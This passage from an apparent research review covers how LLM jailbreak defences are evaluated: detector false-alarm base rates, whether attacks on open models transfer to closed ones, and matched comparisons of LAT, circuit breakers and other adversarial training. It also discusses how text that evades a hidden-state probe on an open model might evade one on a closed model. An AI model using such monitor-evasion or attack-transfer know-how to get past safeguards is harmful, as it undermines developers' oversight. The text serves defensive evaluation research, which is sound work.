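For a detector, the result depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests:

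| Type of request | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or 0.9 per cent. The results would look far better on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, where 99 per cent of alarms would be real. Reducing false alarms to 0.05 per cent of harmless requests, while still catching 90 per cent of attacks, would raise the share of real alarms in ordinary use to about 15 per cent.

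Whether 10,000 false alarms in a million requests are acceptable depends on what the system does after an alarm. They may do very little harm if it only sends the request to a more careful classifier, but they would be intolerable if it suspends the user's account. The test should therefore measure the whole system, including its second checks and penalties, on a realistic mix of traffic.

### What an attack on an open model implies for a closed one

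Many of the strictest tests give the attacker the model's weights. The developer of a closed commercial model might dismiss those results because its users don't have the weights. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a theory of when this is reasonable. Attacks on the input can carry over from one model to another, but attacks on hidden states usually can't unless the two models arrange those states in similar ways.

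Their simplest case has two models that give the same output for every input. The first computes a hidden state φ(*x*) and multiplies it by a list of weights *w* to get a score. The second stores the same information in different coordinates:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x), \qquad \tilde f(x) = (Q^{\top}w)\cdot\big(Q^{-1}\phi(x)\big) = f(x)$$

The matrix *Q* changes the coordinates, but its effects cancel in the final score, so any text that fools the first model also fools the second. If the attacker instead adds a perturbation δ directly to the hidden state, the first model's score changes by *w* · δ and the second's by *w* · *Q*δ, because the second model uses different coordinates.

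With two dimensions and *w* = (1, 0), the perturbation (−1, 0) lowers the first model's score by 1. If everything in the second model is rotated by 90 degrees, the same perturbation doesn't change its score, because the perturbation's direction is perpendicular to the one its score depends on.

For a random rotation in *H* dimensions, Gupta and colleagues calculate how much of the harm carries over when the attacker has chosen the worst perturbation for the first model. If *R* is the harm to the second model divided by the harm to the first, then

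$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.012. The perturbation's effect on the second model therefore averages about 1.2 per cent of its original size, and it is as likely to help that model as to harm it.

The experiments mostly agree with the theory, even though real models are not random rotations of one another. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same design but different random starting points. Attacks on the images carried over between the classifiers, while attacks on hidden states had little effect on other classifiers, except for some success at the first layer. Attacks on language models through continuous embeddings also rarely carried over, except between models whose representations were closely aligned. Text attacks on 16 models that handle both images and text carried over much better, although success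 on other models ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

An attack that breaks a defence by directly altering an open model's hidden states probably won't work unchanged on an unrelated closed model, and outside users of the closed model can't alter its hidden states. The attack still matters to developers who release their model's weights or fear that someone will steal them. It also matters to developers who built a closed model from an open one, because models with a common origin may keep similar representations.

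The theory is much less reassuring when the attacker uses an open model to find adversarial text, because a closed model receives text in the same form and the attack may carry over. The same could be true of detectors. A probe reads hidden states, but the model and probe together turn text into a score, and two such systems trained on similar examples may give similar scores. Text that evades the detector on an open model might then evade the one on a closed model, even though the models' hidden states differ. Gupta and colleagues did not test this, but it would be a useful experiment for any developer who relies on keeping a probe secret.

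A developer should not rely only on attacks developed on other models, because these can make a defence look stronger than it is. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, one adversarially trained classifier was 94.94 per cent accurate under a direct attack and 97.28 per cent accurate under attacks developed on a second model trained the same way. The transferred attacks produced about half as many errors as the direct one. The developer of a closed model has its weights and can run the direct attack, which gives a more cautious estimate of robustness than any outsider could produce.

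### A matched comparison

These tests can show whether defending a model's hidden states works better than defending its input only if the defences are otherwise alike. Published comparisons usually use models that different teams trained on different data with different amounts of computation. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that the released Llama-3-8B model with circuit breakers scored 7.20 on a conversation test, compared with 6.44 for the undefended model. When the researchers retrained the defence from the official recipe, it lowered the score by 0.18. Anyone who used the released model in a comparison would have credited circuit breakers with an improvement that the recipe didn't reproduce.

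A fair experiment would give each copy of one language model a different defence: a gradient penalty on its embeddings, latent adversarial training, a target for the entropy of its predictions, training on a wide range of generated prompts, or ordinary refusal training. Confidence defences such as the entropy target mainly address membership inference and backdoors, so testing only jailbreaks would put them at a disadvantage. Every copy should therefore also contain the same planted backdoor and the same artificial private records.

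*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), a study of how adversarial training affects a model's internal structure, shows how to match training data across models. Every model started from the same copy of GPT-2, saw the same billion tokens in the same order and trained for 1,908 steps. The models still used different amounts of computation, because the adversarial versions also ran a ten-step search for perturbations. A comparison of defences should count the computation used for that search, for generating prompts and for tuning settings.

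Training every defence on the same data is hard, because the purpose of the distributional defence is to add data. Researchers could train each of the other defences twice, once on the original prompts and once with the generated prompts added. Comparing the two versions of a defence would show the effect of the added coverage, and comparing different defences trained on the same prompts would show the effect of where each one intervenes.

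The developer would then adjust each defence until all the copies refused the same share of harmless requests and had nearly equal scores on general knowledge, and would report any defence that could not reach this common level at any strength. Separate teams, each told which defence they faced, would attack the copies with equal budgets of time and computation. The test would need roughly 430 harmful requests for each defence to have a good chance of distinguishing a success rate of 5 per cent from one of 10 per cent, far more than the 40 to 100 used in many papers. The developer would also repeat the training with different random starting points to see how much of any difference was due to chance.

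A search of work published up to October 2026 found no experiment that compares all four kinds of defence in this way. The closest comparison is in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tests adversarial training on tokens (R2D2), embeddings (continuous training) and hidden states (LAT) in three models trained to classify film reviews. The GCG attack succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time on each undefended model. The last column gives the computation per training step as a multiple of LAT's.

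| Model | Training | Accuracy, no attack (%) | GCG success (%) | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | R2D2 | 100 | 58 | 22.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continuous | 98 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LAT | 95 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | R2D2 | 96 | 35 | 5.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Continuous | 97 | 35 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | LAT | 95 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | R2D2 | 100 | 19 | 5.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Continuous | 98 | 19 | 1.1 |
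| Pythia-1.4B | LAT | 96 | 14 | 1.0 |

LAT resisted GCG best on all three models and used the least computation per step. This is encouraging for defences inside the model, but LAT also had the lowest accuracy each time, by 1 to 5 points. It updated all of a model's weights, while continuous training updated less than 1 per cent, so LAT's advantage may come from its greater freedom to change the model. The attacks He and colleagues used only added tokens to the end of a review and were not designed for particular defences. Against random additions, continuous training did slightly better than LAT on Qwen.

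*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) covers more defences that act on hidden states. It trains six defences, including circuit breakers, LAT and ReFAT, on six families of model. But it studies attackers who edit a model's weights to remove its refusals, and its main comparison on Llama 3 uses released models that others had trained.

A standard test procedure would make later comparisons easier. With earlier versions of the MLCommons benchmark, it was hard to tell whether a difference in results came from the system or from how it was tested, so *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sets out a complete procedure. Testers still need attackers who adapt to each defence, but they can keep the requests, scoring and reporting the same across defences.

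Researchers should also state in advance what each outcome would mean, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* does for its own tests. If LAT still beat embedding perturbations when both updated the same weights and refused equally often, and informed attackers could not close the gap, that would be good evidence for defending hidden states. If the gap disappeared once both had trained on the generated prompts, coverage would better explain LAT's advantage. If every defence failed at about the same attack budget, where a defence intervenes would matter much less than advocates of hidden-state defences have supposed.
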